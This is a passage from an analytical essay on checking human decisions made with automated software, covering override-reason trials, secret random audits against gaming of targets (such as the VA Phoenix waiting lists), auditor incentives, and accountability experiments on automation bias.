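Spanish police and Polish job-center staff worked under the same kind of rule. Such a rule very likely lowers disagreement, because accepting is less work than disagreeing. None of the three cases shows how large the effect is, since that would require comparing similar decisions made with and without the rule.

The claims office could run a simple one-month trial to measure whether requiring a written reason changes how often examiners override the software. The software would randomly choose which files require a written reason for an override, and would tell examiners at the start of each file whether the requirement applied. With 5,000 files in each group and an override rate near 10%, a difference of more than about 1.2 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

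Abolishing written reasons would make it harder for an organization to learn what its system is missing. Requiring reasons for some acceptances as well only slightly reduces the time examiners save by accepting. If an explanation takes ten minutes and the office requires one for every rejection and for one in ten acceptances, accepting still saves nine minutes on average. A short reason code for every decision would remove most of the difference, but examiners in a hurry would probably pick the same code each time.

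### Which defenses have evidence behind them

Checking a secret random sample against original evidence is a proven way to find false figures. The Phoenix sample of 226 appointments was enough to establish that about 84% of new patients, give or take five percentage points, had waited over 14 days. The official figure was 43%. As with comprehension audits, a small sample can reveal a widespread problem but may well miss a rare one.

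Such checks may also deter gaming, but this is less certain. Bevan and Hood propose unpredictable monitoring for that purpose but don't test it. They do give good reasons to keep the timing secret. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. The VA's investigators arrived unannounced so that managers would have no time to alter data or coach staff.

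Thresholds may also need to be secret. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old death records would have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think he would probably have stayed below any threshold he knew about. Similarly, if staff know that an office investigates whenever the override rate halves, the office should expect them to keep the fall just short of that, at 45% for example.

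Using several measures helps only if people can't satisfy them all with the same trick. England had dozens of targets, and people still gamed them. In Phoenix, the shares of patients seen within seven and 14 days both depended on dates that schedulers entered, so false or late entries could improve both. The survey of English emergency patients was more useful because hospitals did not control the answers.

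The claims office could apply this to its override quota by also reporting the share of overrides that proved right. Random rejections would lower that share from 17% to about 4%. The office could also ignore payout changes below some minimum, so that one-dollar edits wouldn't count toward the quota. This combination is a proposal, and examiners might find an unforeseen way around it.

Independent auditors have been good at finding gaming but poor at ending it. In five of the nine English organizations that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, the changes were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. But the VA's watchdog had already published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and regional reviewers had found in 2012 and 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. In May 2013 a senior VA official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify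 that their hospitals followed those rules.

Auditors also need an incentive to find the truth. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories were judged by the same production figures as the managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged false reports. Bevan and Hood suspect that British ministers had a similar motive for not examining the figures too closely. The embedded auditors that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies would face this problem if they were judged by how many teams passed.

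Bevan and Hood also recommend visits in person, partly because employees tell inspectors about problems. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always left with a useful tip from an employee. Employees in Phoenix also had useful information. In July 2013 an analyst there objected by email to calling the program a success when veterans were waiting weeks to be offered an appointment, and the email reached the director.

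Organizations can also keep a measure out of individual appraisals, which removes much of the motive to game it. The VA dropped the 14-day goal from performance contracts after the interim report, but the final report came out only three months later and does not assess the effect. Removing such incentives may also weaken the pressure to improve. In the parts of the UK where governments measured waiting times without strong penalties, gaming was less tempting, but waits generally didn't fall.

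That drawback matters less for an indicator meant to warn. The claims office could reward examiners for the accuracy of their final decisions, measured by random audit, and use planted errors only to judge whether examiners as a group are still paying attention. It would have to keep individual scores on the planted errors out of promotion decisions. No study reviewed here has tested whether control indicators stay more accurate under this arrangement.

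### Making people answer for how they decide

Psychologists have tested a different remedy, telling people that they will have to justify their work. In an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, participants used an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

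The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also stress whether people felt accountable, though an employer can tell staff they are accountable much more easily than it can make them feel that way.

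These experiments also don't show that people should be held accountable for their process rather than their results. In the 2000 experiment, the groups that improved were held accountable for performance or accuracy. The argument for asking about process is that an examiner judged only by results can safely copy a program that is nearly always right, but an examiner who must describe the evidence she weighed has to look at some evidence.

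The claims office could try this by choosing two of each examiner's decisions at random every week, approvals as well as overrides, and asking her to explain how she reached them. At ten minutes each, that would take 20 examiners less than seven hours a week in total. The conversations would need to happen within a day or so, while she still remembers the file. The questioner would need to read the file first, because otherwise an examiner who had read only the program's summary could repeat it and pass.
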